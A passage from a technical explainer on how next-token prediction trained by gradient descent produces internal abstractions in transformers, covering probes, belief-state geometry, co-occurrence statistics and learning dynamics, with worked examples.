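# How gradient descent on next-token prediction produces internal abstractions in neural networks

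## Next-token prediction, gradient descent and what counts as an internal abstraction

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens. Developers train the model by next-token prediction. They run it on a very large body of text, compare its probabilities at each point with the token that actually came next, and adjust its weights to make that token slightly more probable. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody labels the text to identify its nouns, date its events or map out the situation it describes.

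Researchers nevertheless find such things inside trained models. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) read parts of speech, grammatical relations and types of named entity from the internal activity of two Pythia models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that the months of the year lie on a circle in both word embeddings and large models. Researchers can even read the positions of the discs on the board from OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. These quantities are latent variables, which shape the text without appearing in it as tokens.

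*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes growing evidence that a network holds more at each point in the text than what helps it predict the next token. It also describes why one might expect otherwise, since the training penalty at each point depends only on that token. Any explanation has to start from the parts of the network and the exact form of the signal that trains them.

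### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers, and the usual way of describing their insides goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it takes from a learned table called the embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads and adds to. If *h*ₗ stands for the stream after layer *l*, then one layer does the following, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with a rescaling step left out:

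*h*′ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attn(*h*ₗ₋₁)

*h*ₗ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Since each layer only adds, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer writes its negative.

Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's stream: a query, a key and a value. At a given token, the head multiplies the query with the keys of only that token and earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the token's stream. The explainer *Understanding LLMs* gives the example "I swam near the river bank", where the embedding alone would leave "bank" ambiguous, but a head can carry information from "river" into the stream at "bank".

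The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time:

MLP(*h*) = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

Here *W*₁ maps the stream to a longer list, typically four times as long, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and *W*₂ maps the result back to the size of the stream. In the original transformer, σ replaced every negative number with zero. Each entry in the long list, after σ, is a neuron, and its value for a given token is its activation. "Activation" also refers to any other number or vector that the network computes along the way, including the residual stream.

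After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix *U* that holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token *i* is the dot product of its output vector with the final hidden vector *h*, so that *s* = *Uh*, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities: *p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ). The layers between embedding and unembedding are what let the model use earlier context. Elhage and colleagues point out that without them, a model could use only the current token, so at best it would reproduce how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

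The network applies the same weights at every position. During training it predicts the next token at each position in a passage, and gradient descent adds up the corrections from all these predictions to update each weight. A computation learned because it helps at one position will therefore run at the others too.

### The signal that trains it

The cross-entropy loss at one position is

*L* = −log *p*(next token)

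which is zero if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and about 1.2 if it gave 0.3. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers this number. That direction depends on how the loss responds to the scores. If the correct token is *c*, putting the softmax into the loss gives *L* = −*s*꜀ + log Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ). The derivative of the second term with respect to *s*ᵢ is just *p*ᵢ, and the first term contributes −1 when *i* is the correct token and nothing otherwise. With *y* for the vector that has a 1 at the correct token and zeros elsewhere:

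gradient on the scores = *p* − *y*

gradient on the final hidden vector = *U*ᵀ(*p* − *y*)

The second line follows from the first by the chain rule, because *s* = *Uh*. It is the sum of the output vectors, each multiplied by the error on its token. The same error scales the gradient on each output vector, which is (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*h* for token *i* (*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, 2025).

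Take a vocabulary of three tokens with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a hidden vector of about (0.46, −0.05). The probabilities come out at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the second token is the correct one, the error is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), and the gradient on the hidden vector is

0.5 × (1, 0) − 0.7 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 0) = (0.3, −0.7)

A step of size 0.1 against the gradient moves the hidden vector by (−0.03, +0.07). The probabilities become roughly (0.479, 0.318, 0.203), and the loss falls from 1.204 to 1.147. The third token's probability also rises slightly, even though that token was wrong. Its output vector points away from that of the first token, so moving the hidden vector away from the first also moves it towards the third. In a real model, many thousands of tokens share a much smaller number of dimensions, so nearly every correction for one token also affects others.

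One token is of course a poor sample of what could have come next. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, splits the error into two parts: the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and the noise from seeing a single outcome. The noise averages to zero. Over many occurrences of a context, then, the pull on the hidden vector is *U*ᵀ(*p* − π), where π is the true distribution of the next token. This is where latent variables get a hold on the loss. After "the lake froze over in", the months do not have equal probabilities, and a model that ignores the season pays for it, though no token in the phrase names one. (Many recent models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 among them, also train on tokens further ahead. Those additional losses have the same form, with a later token as the target.)

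The hidden vector is an activation, however, and gradient descent changes weights. It can move the vector only by way of the weights that produced it, and backpropagation is the procedure that works out how. It applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. Write *g*ₗ for the gradient on the residual streams after layer *l*, at all positions together. If the layer adds some function *F* of its input, then

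*g*ₗ₋₁ = *g*ₗ + *J*ᵀ*g*ₗ

where *J* is the table of derivatives of *F*'s outputs with respect to its inputs. The first term carries the error back unchanged, through the running sum. The second carries it through whatever the layer computed, and where the layer is an attention layer this takes the error to earlier tokens as well. At each stop the weights get their share. For *W*₂ in an MLP, the gradient is the error arriving at the MLP's output multiplied by the neurons' activations, so a neuron that was active when the error arose has its output weights changed in proportion, and a silent one keeps its output weights as they were. The derivation in *GRACE* (2026), a method for choosing training data, treats the gradients on the final hidden vectors as the common source of all these earlier updates.

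These formulas do not refer to grammar, seasons or boards. If a network learns to track them, the cause must lie in the text, the architecture, or the path that gradient descent takes.

### Internal abstractions, and two tests for them

An internal abstraction is a pattern in a network's activations that tracks a latent variable across many different inputs. A neuron that is active on the word "December" may only detect that word, whereas an abstraction for the time of year should also respond to mentions of frost on a windscreen or the last week before the school holidays. The pattern is often a direction in activation space along which one concept varies. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of a concept and it causally affects what the model does. Researchers have a separate test for each condition.

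A linear probe tests whether a latent variable can be predicted from a network's activations. The researcher runs the trained network on inputs for which the variable is known, records the activations *h* at some layer, and fits a simple model to them. For a numerical variable *z*, the model is *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are fitted. If the probe predicts well on inputs not used to fit it, the variable can be read from that layer.

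A high score can still come from the probe itself. With enough labelled examples, it may memorise that "table" is a noun. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced tasks in which each word type gets a random label, so that only memorisation can succeed. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the random one. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. A low score doesn't prove that the network fails to represent a quantity, because the researcher may have described the quantity in terms that differ from the network's encoding. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress this dependence on the researcher's description in *A Survey on the Linear Representation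 Hypothesis*.

However good a probe is, its success shows that information is present at a layer but not whether any later layer uses it, because researchers train the probe separately, after training the network. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers altered the training data so that a linguistic property had the same value in every example and could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the resulting models.

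To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers change the activations while the network runs and observe the effect on the output. They can add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, delete the component along it, or copy in activations from a run on a different input. If adding a supposed "winter" direction raises the probability of "January" and lowers that of "July", the direction influences the prediction. It may influence other things too, and Barez and colleagues warn that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but doesn't explain the mechanism.

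In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read the nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions the probe had found did not reduce the network's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one.

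*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting a probe's direction usually leaves the information in place, so it would be premature to conclude that the network had no use for depth. Suppose a network stores a quantity *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy gives (0, *y*), and a new probe reads the second without loss. In Jiang's experiments, a refitted probe recovered its accuracy every time. The test gave evidence about whether the models needed the information only when Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71 and 89 percent of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3 percent for random deletions of the same size. Sharma and colleagues also found, with further interventions, that the depth and distance directions help to set the attention link. The safe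 reading of their result is only that the network depends on the link, which the probe's score could not have established.

The gap also appears in ordinary language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between a category and its members can be read from Llama and Qwen3 models, but that in Qwen3 14B the directions often have only a weak effect on the words the model predicts. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects, where swapping some middle-layer activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

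### Three questions and four explanations

Arguments about internal abstractions often run together three questions with different kinds of answer.

The source of the text alone determines what an ideal predictor must compute. For example, to predict the right closing bracket, any predictor needs the type of the most recent bracket still open, though it can store this in any form.

Many settings of the weights give the same predictions, and the one that gradient descent reaches depends on the architecture, the data and the starting point. The bracket networks, for example, could have kept a running list of open brackets in the residual stream, but training instead produced an attention link that fetches the matching bracket when needed.

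Sharma and colleagues found depth because they knew to look for it and could calculate it. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may represent concepts people have no description for, which searching with a list of human labels would not find.

There are four main explanations of internal abstractions. The first holds that a network must track the hidden state of the process that produces the text in order to predict it accurately. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that the activations linearly represent probabilities over such states. The second holds that word co-occurrence statistics determine what a network learns, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) adds that training picks up the strongest patterns first. The third holds that training is biased towards compact solutions with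 separable parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) observed this bias early in training, even where such a solution made the predictions less accurate. The fourth and most deflationary explanation holds that training produces many local rules whose combined effect can be mistaken for a model of the world. This would fit the later reports, cited by Rofin and colleagues, that OthelloGPT's representation of the board is fragile.

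## The view that accurate prediction requires tracking hidden states

Suppose the source of a text has a hidden state that changes from time to time and affects which token comes next. A predictor has access only to the tokens, so the best it can do is assign a probability to each possible state and update these probabilities with every new token. Together, these probabilities are called the belief state. Shai and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict such a source will come to represent this belief state in its activations.

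### The belief state and its update

The standard model of such a source is the hidden Markov model, in which the current state alone determines the odds of the next token and the next state. Once the state is fixed, earlier tokens add nothing about what will follow. So

P(future | past) = Σₛ P(future | state *s*) × P(state *s* | past)

The first factor depends only on the source, so the past affects the prediction only through the second factor, which is the belief state. If two passages lead to the same belief state, each continuation has the same probability after both, and a predictor can ignore all other differences between them.

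If two pasts imply different futures, a predictor that treats them as the same will eventually give the wrong probabilities. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) made this precise by grouping together all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the future. They proved that these groups, which they call causal states, are the smallest summary of the past that allows accurate prediction.

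Take a source with two states, A and B. The state persists from one token to the next with probability 0.9. The source emits token 0 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits token 1. Let *b* be the belief in A before a token arrives. If the token is 0, Bayes' rule gives

*b*⁺ = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.3(1 − *b*))

and allowing for a possible switch gives the belief for the next step:

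*b*′ = 0.9*b*⁺ + 0.1(1 − *b*⁺)

Starting from *b* = 0.5, a single 0 gives *b*⁺ = 0.4/0.55 ≈ 0.727 and *b*′ ≈ 0.68. The probability that the next token is also 0 is then 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32 ≈ 0.64. Further tokens work the same way:

| Tokens so far | Belief in A for the next step | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0, 0 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
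| 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens in a different order. Counting zeros would not be enough, because recent tokens are better evidence about the current state than old ones.

With more states the two steps combine into one formula. Let *T*⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a source in state *i* emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. Then, with *b* now a row of probabilities,

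*b*′ = *b* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of *b* *T*⁽ˣ⁾)

The tables stay the same from passage to passage, so a network can store what it needs from them in its weights. The belief state changes with every token, so the network has to recompute it in its activations. Shai and colleagues stress that learning the tables is separate from tracking the belief state, and that predicting a source's output is often more complicated than generating it.

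The argument applies to any set of token sequences, because any such set can be treated as the output of a hidden Markov model if the model may have infinitely many states. The hidden state can include which of several sources a passage comes from. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) use this in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* to explain why language models get better at a task as they read more of the prompt. They argue that a model trained on many sources must adapt to its context to predict well, so this ability follows from ordinary training.

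### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues tested the idea on a source called Mess3 because they could calculate its belief states. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, one for each state. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

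A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves every point in the triangle according to the update formula, and a sequence of tokens applies these moves in order. The beliefs that can arise form a fractal, a shape made of copies of itself. A network would be unlikely to match such an intricate pattern by accident.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer, with a 64-dimensional residual stream, to predict the next token in ten-token sequences. They then calculated the ideal belief state for every input and fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to those beliefs. The fractal appeared in the fitted points. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result held when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest.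 When they fitted it to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

This experiment alone doesn't show that the network tracks more about the state than it needs to predict the next token. In Mess3, the probability of each token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in its state, so the correct next-token probabilities determine the belief state, and vice versa.

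A second source separates belief states from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both. Several of the 36 possible belief states therefore give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between belief states in the network's activations. Distances between the ideal belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31 percent.

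This result required joining the activations of all the layers. No single layer represented the belief states well, and the final layer had lost much of the information. So the network held the distinctions, but no layer contained a complete belief state that later layers could use.

Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, extended the Mess3 experiment to 10 million training steps, ten times the original number. Across 16 networks, the error in the belief states fell as the loss approached the best possible value. In one run of 100 million steps, however, the error later rose again and began to level off. A finite transformer can't express the exact Bayesian belief, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may settle on a nearby representation that the transformer can express.

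### How attention approximates the update

The Bayesian update is sequential, since each belief is calculated from the one before. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and an attention head can only take a weighted sum. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the update becomes under this restriction. Each token contributes a correction of its own, calculated as if it were the only token observed:

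belief ≈ *b*₀ + Σₙ λⁿ × (correction from the token *n* steps back)

Here *b*₀ is the belief before any token, and λ is the fraction of the information about the state that survives one step. In the two-state source above, λ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A single 0 raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.727, a correction of 0.227. One step later, the correction has shrunk to 0.8 × 0.227 ≈ 0.182, which gives the correct belief of 0.68. After two zeros, the sum is 0.5 + 0.182 + 0.145 ≈ 0.83, whereas the Bayesian belief is 0.78. After four, the sum is 1.04, which is not a valid probability, and the correct value is 0.84. The sum overshoots because it counts each zero in full, although a zero is weaker evidence when the belief in A is already high. Correcting this requires a nonlinear operation, which the MLP can provide in a transformer.

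Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. The attention weights depended almost entirely on the distance between tokens. In one network, the source moved to each of the other states with probability *x* = 0.15, and each step back multiplied the weights by about 1 − 3*x* = 0.55, as the formula predicts. The value vectors formed three clusters, one per token, pointing towards the corners of the triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of separate corrections, and the MLP then warped it into the fractal of the full Bayesian beliefs. The match after attention was close for some settings of the source and gradually worsened outside them.

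The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If *x* is greater than 1/3, the source tends to leave its current state and λ is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Single-head networks did perform worse on such sources. With a second head, the networks learned the predicted solution, in which the two heads write vectors pointing in opposite directions.

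This is unusually detailed evidence that the source and the architecture together determine what a network computes. As Piotrowski and colleagues say, it is still an open question why gradient descent finds these circuits.

### Whether a transformer needs the belief state

The theorem behind the argument applies most directly to recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep all their memory in a single state that they overwrite, so they cannot recover information they drop. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to transformers, with the layers of the residual stream at every position together containing all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. But a transformer keeps its activations for every earlier token, and its attention heads can read them later.

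*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a small counterexample to this view for the final layer. A source produces either ACA or BCB, with equal probability. The second token is always C, so a network can compute the same final vector after A as after B and still predict C perfectly. To predict the third token, it looks up the first. The shared vector is not a belief state, because it doesn't determine whether the sequence ends in A or B.

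The hypothesis about all layers together holds in this case, since the residual stream at the first position starts as the embedding of A or B. It fails if the sequences are ACCA and BCCB. The stream at the second position then starts as the embedding of C, and no layer has to add information about the first token, because an attention head can retrieve it at the third position. Training may still add this information at the second position, since errors at later tokens also change the computation at earlier ones, but perfect prediction doesn't require it.

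*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) makes the general point that a summary of the past can be sufficient for predicting the next token without being sufficient for predicting the whole future. In Hong's example, one part of a hidden vector determines the probabilities of the next token, while the unembedding ignores the other part, which drifts at random. Some recent methods run a model forward on its own hidden vectors without producing tokens. In this example, the expected squared error of such a run grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though the next-token loss is as low as it can be.

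The loss also doesn't determine the form of the representation. Multiplying the final hidden vector *h* by any invertible matrix *G* and replacing the unembedding *U* with *UG*⁻¹ leaves every score the same, because *UG*⁻¹*Gh* = *Uh*. A linear probe can adjust to this change, but it would fail on some other encodings. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the random-bits source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Trained networks do represent belief states linearly, but this results from training, and the theory of prediction doesn't explain it.

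Experiments are therefore needed to find out what trained networks do when predicting the next token requires less than the full state. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks trained on the moves of a random walker on a grid. In the simplest version, the walker must be back at its starting point after exactly 20 moves. Position and elapsed time determine the odds of all later moves, but the odds for the next move depend only on the walker's displacement from the start divided by the number of moves left. A walker five squares to the right of the start with 15 moves left goes left with probability 4/9, right with probability 1/9, and up or down with probability 2/9 each. The odds are the same for a walker four squares to the right with 12 moves left.

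The transformers predicted as well as possible, and they represented more than they needed to predict the next move. Just after attention, the walker's average displacement and elapsed time accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variation in the activations. In another version, obstacles gave three squares the same odds for the next move, but the network still represented them differently. Later layers converted this representation of the walker's situation into the odds for the next move.

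The network may hold this extra information mainly because attention computes the position so easily, which would make the result weaker support for Shai and colleagues than it first appears. The attention head gave nearly equal weight to all moves so far. Its value vectors placed left opposite right and up opposite down, so their average was the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves. This single averaging step discards the order of the moves and keeps the position. Sixty recurrent networks reached the same loss, and probes could read position and time from their hidden states too, but there these quantities were mixed with other information and didn't form a separate stage.

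On a harder problem, a transformer's summary of the past can be much less orderly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. On held-out routes, its preferred next turn was always legal. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can be continued in the same ways, but the network continued both identically in only 65 percent of cases. Training the network to also predict its own next hidden vector, which pushes it towards a belief state, raised the figure to 71 percent.

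This result is consistent with the theorem, which is about predictors that give every turn its exact probability, a much harder task than choosing a legal turn. But the result shows that the theorem guarantees little for a network that predicts well but not perfectly, as every large language model does.

### Belief states in natural text

The sources in the experiments by Shai and colleagues had three to five hidden states and at most three distinct tokens. A belief over *N* states takes *N* − 1 dimensions. For a board game, let alone English, such a belief would not fit in the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it. It could, for example, keep a separate belief about each independent part of the source, as *Transformers learn factored representations* proposes. Nobody can list the hidden states of English, so researchers cannot compute an ideal belief to compare with the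 activations.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem by adding a hidden state to otherwise ordinary text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its residual stream, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions. Jerpelea arranged the directions in a ring, and the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone.

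A linear probe on its best layer accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the ideal beliefs. It identified the active direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the source and 12.5 percent for guessing. Most of the 49 percent doesn't depend on having learned how the state moves. Jerpelea trained a second network on documents in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, and a probe on that network still accounted for 41 percent of the variation on the original documents. The second network could recognise the traces each direction leaves in the text, but its training documents didn't follow the ring. The remaining 8 points are the better evidence for belief updating. The two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowledge of the ring doesn't help.

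In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an existing model that had not been deliberately trained to have them. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, and looked for groups of features whose joint activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron, as beliefs over three or four states would. Levinson selected 13 groups. If a group encodes a belief, the position inside the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test for points near the corners, points in the interior, or both. None of three randomly assembled groups passed.

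In one of the five, the corners corresponded roughly to writing in the first, second and third person, and pushing the activations towards a corner tended to change the model's text to match. Even there, the position predicted better than the best single feature only near the corners. It predicted worse in the interior, where the model would be undecided between states and a belief should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

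## The view that statistics of text fix what is learned, strongest pattern first

A rival explanation starts from how often each word appears in each context, which is easy to count, unlike the hidden states of English. On this view, a network separates animals from plants because words for animals follow similar contexts, and it does so early in training because the pattern is strong. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) argues for this view of next-token prediction in general. Karkada and colleagues argue for it for particular families of words, such as the months, where they can calculate the shape the vectors should form.

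### From word2vec to a table of contexts and tokens

The idea is older than transformers. Since at least 1990, researchers had obtained useful word vectors by compressing tables of which words appear in which documents. Word2vec, a program from 2013, seemed to work differently. It gives every word a vector that stays the same in every context, and trains these vectors to predict which words appear near each other, without building a table. In its best-known version, each real pair of nearby words is mixed with *k* random pairs, and the program is trained to distinguish the real pair from the random ones using only the dot product of a word vector *w* and a neighbour vector *c*.

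Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their separate frequencies. When this pair comes up in training, the odds that it is real are *P*ᵢⱼ to *kP*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The best possible dot product is the logarithm of those odds:

*w*ᵢ·*c*ⱼ = log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) − log *k*

Levy and Goldberg published this result in 2014. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which is zero if they co-occur as often as expected by chance and about 1.39 if they co-occur four times as often. So word2vec in effect factorises a table. It finds two sets of short vectors whose dot products reproduce the table's entries as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

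A language model predicts from a whole context, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis use a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average from its entries to get the centred data-sparsity matrix. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and *n* of them follow a context, that context's column holds 1 − *n*/*V* for those tokens and −*n*/*V* for the rest. With a vocabulary of four tokens, two of which follow the context, the entries are 0.5 and −0.5.

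The table ignores how often each token follows a context because of how the cross-entropy loss treats tokens that never follow. If two tokens follow a context with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the best gap between their scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A token that never follows should get a probability of zero, which no finite gap can produce, so its score keeps falling relative to the others as long as training continues, and this gap eventually becomes much larger than the finite ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis build on an earlier proof for the limit of endless training, where the data-sparsity matrix is a good proxy for the pattern the scores approach. Real training stops well short of that limit, so frequencies should matter too.

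Training fits the vectors to this table by gradient descent. The average gradient for a final hidden vector is *U*ᵀ(*p* − π), where *p* is the model's predicted distribution and π is the true next-token distribution. The text affects this gradient only through π. The contexts "The organism that grows roots is" and "The organism that has green leaves is" have similar continuations, so training moves their vectors closer together. It does the same to the output vectors of "apple" and "tulip", because those words follow similar contexts. If the columns of *H* are the context vectors, the model's scores form the table *UH*, and lowering the loss amounts to factorising the data.

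The argument assumes that each context vector can move freely, as if the network stored a separate vector for every context in a lookup table. A transformer computes all its context vectors from the same weights, so a change that moves one usually moves others. Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume the network is expressive enough that this doesn't matter. Their main analysis also assumes the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whereas those in large language models have fewer.

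### The modes of the table

Singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of independent patterns:

table = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a singular mode. The list *u* gives every word a weight, the list *v* gives every context a weight, and the number *s* is the mode's strength. A mode raises the entry for a word and a context if their weights have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ. The modes are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the first few give the closest approximation to the table possible with that many modes.

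Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrate this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest mode separates animals from plants. It gives positive weights to "dog", "shark" and the context "hunts in groups", and negative weights to "apple", "tulip" and the context "uses sunlight for food". The next mode separates mammals such as "dog" and "cat" from "trout" and "eagle". Combining the signs of these modes with the sign of the fourth picks out the cats. These categories came entirely from which subjects follow which attributes, and trained word and context vectors formed the same clusters.

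In more natural text, a single mode rarely matches a concept that a person would name. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built a table of 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and grouped the words by the signs of their weights on several modes at once. Words with positive weights on both of the first two modes were verbs. The third mode separated past tense from present, and the fifth separated the "-ing" forms. Text from Wikipedia produced groups of months, numbers and units.

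This is good evidence that the table contains grammar, but weaker evidence that the modes are the units in which a network stores it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged the groups by eye, chose the number of modes that gave the most recognisable groups, and found that many combinations of signs gave no coherent group. The table for GPT-2 would have been too large to factorise, so they looked at the model's trained vectors instead. They found meaningful groups there but could not compare them with the modes of its training text.

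### Why the strongest mode comes first

The explanation for the order of learning comes from a study of much simpler networks. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied networks that only multiply their input by one table of weights and then another, trained to reduce squared error on uncorrelated inputs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis noticed that a model with free context vectors has exactly this form. Its input only identifies the context, the first table looks up the context's vector, and the second is the unembedding.

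Suppose the starting weights line up with the modes of the data. Each mode then develops independently of the others. Its current strength in the network is a product *a* = *bc*, with one number from each layer, and gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

d*b*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *a*)/τ

d*c*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *a*)/τ

where *s* is the mode's strength in the data and τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. If *b* and *c* start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

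d*a*/d*t* = (*b*² + *c*²)(*s* − *a*)/τ = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ

The factor *s* − *a* is the part of the mode still to be learned. The factor *a* appears because each layer's gradient passes through the other layer, so when both numbers are tiny, neither can change quickly. A mode therefore grows slowly at first, then rises steeply and levels off at *s*. Solving the equation gives the time at which it reaches half its final strength:

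*t* = (τ/2*s*) log((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the starting value. Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to the mode's strength.

This example uses an invented table of four words and four contexts, with each context most typical of one word. Its entries are graded, unlike those of the data-sparsity matrix, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Dog context | Cat context | Rose context | Tulip context |
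|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| cat | 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| rose | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| tulip | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, has strength 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates dog from cat, has strength 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and so does the pattern that separates rose from tulip. The pattern that treats all four words alike has strength 0, since every row sums to zero.

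If every mode starts at 0.001, the split between animals and plants reaches half strength at about 1.33τ and the two finer splits at about 6.2τ. Between those times, the network separates animals from plants but barely distinguishes the members of each group. At 3τ, its scores in the dog context are 0.76 for "dog", 0.74 for "cat" and −0.75 for both plants. With only one hidden dimension, it would never learn the finer splits, because Saxe and colleagues' networks can settle only on the strongest modes that fit in their hidden dimensions.

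The order depends on having two layers that both start small. A single layer would follow d*a*/d*t* = (*s* − *a*)/τ and reach half strength at 0.69τ for every mode. Two layers can behave similarly if one starts much larger than the other. The difference λ = *b*² − *c*² stays constant during training, which turns the learning equation into

d*a*/d*t* = √(λ² + 4*a*²) (*s* − *a*)/τ

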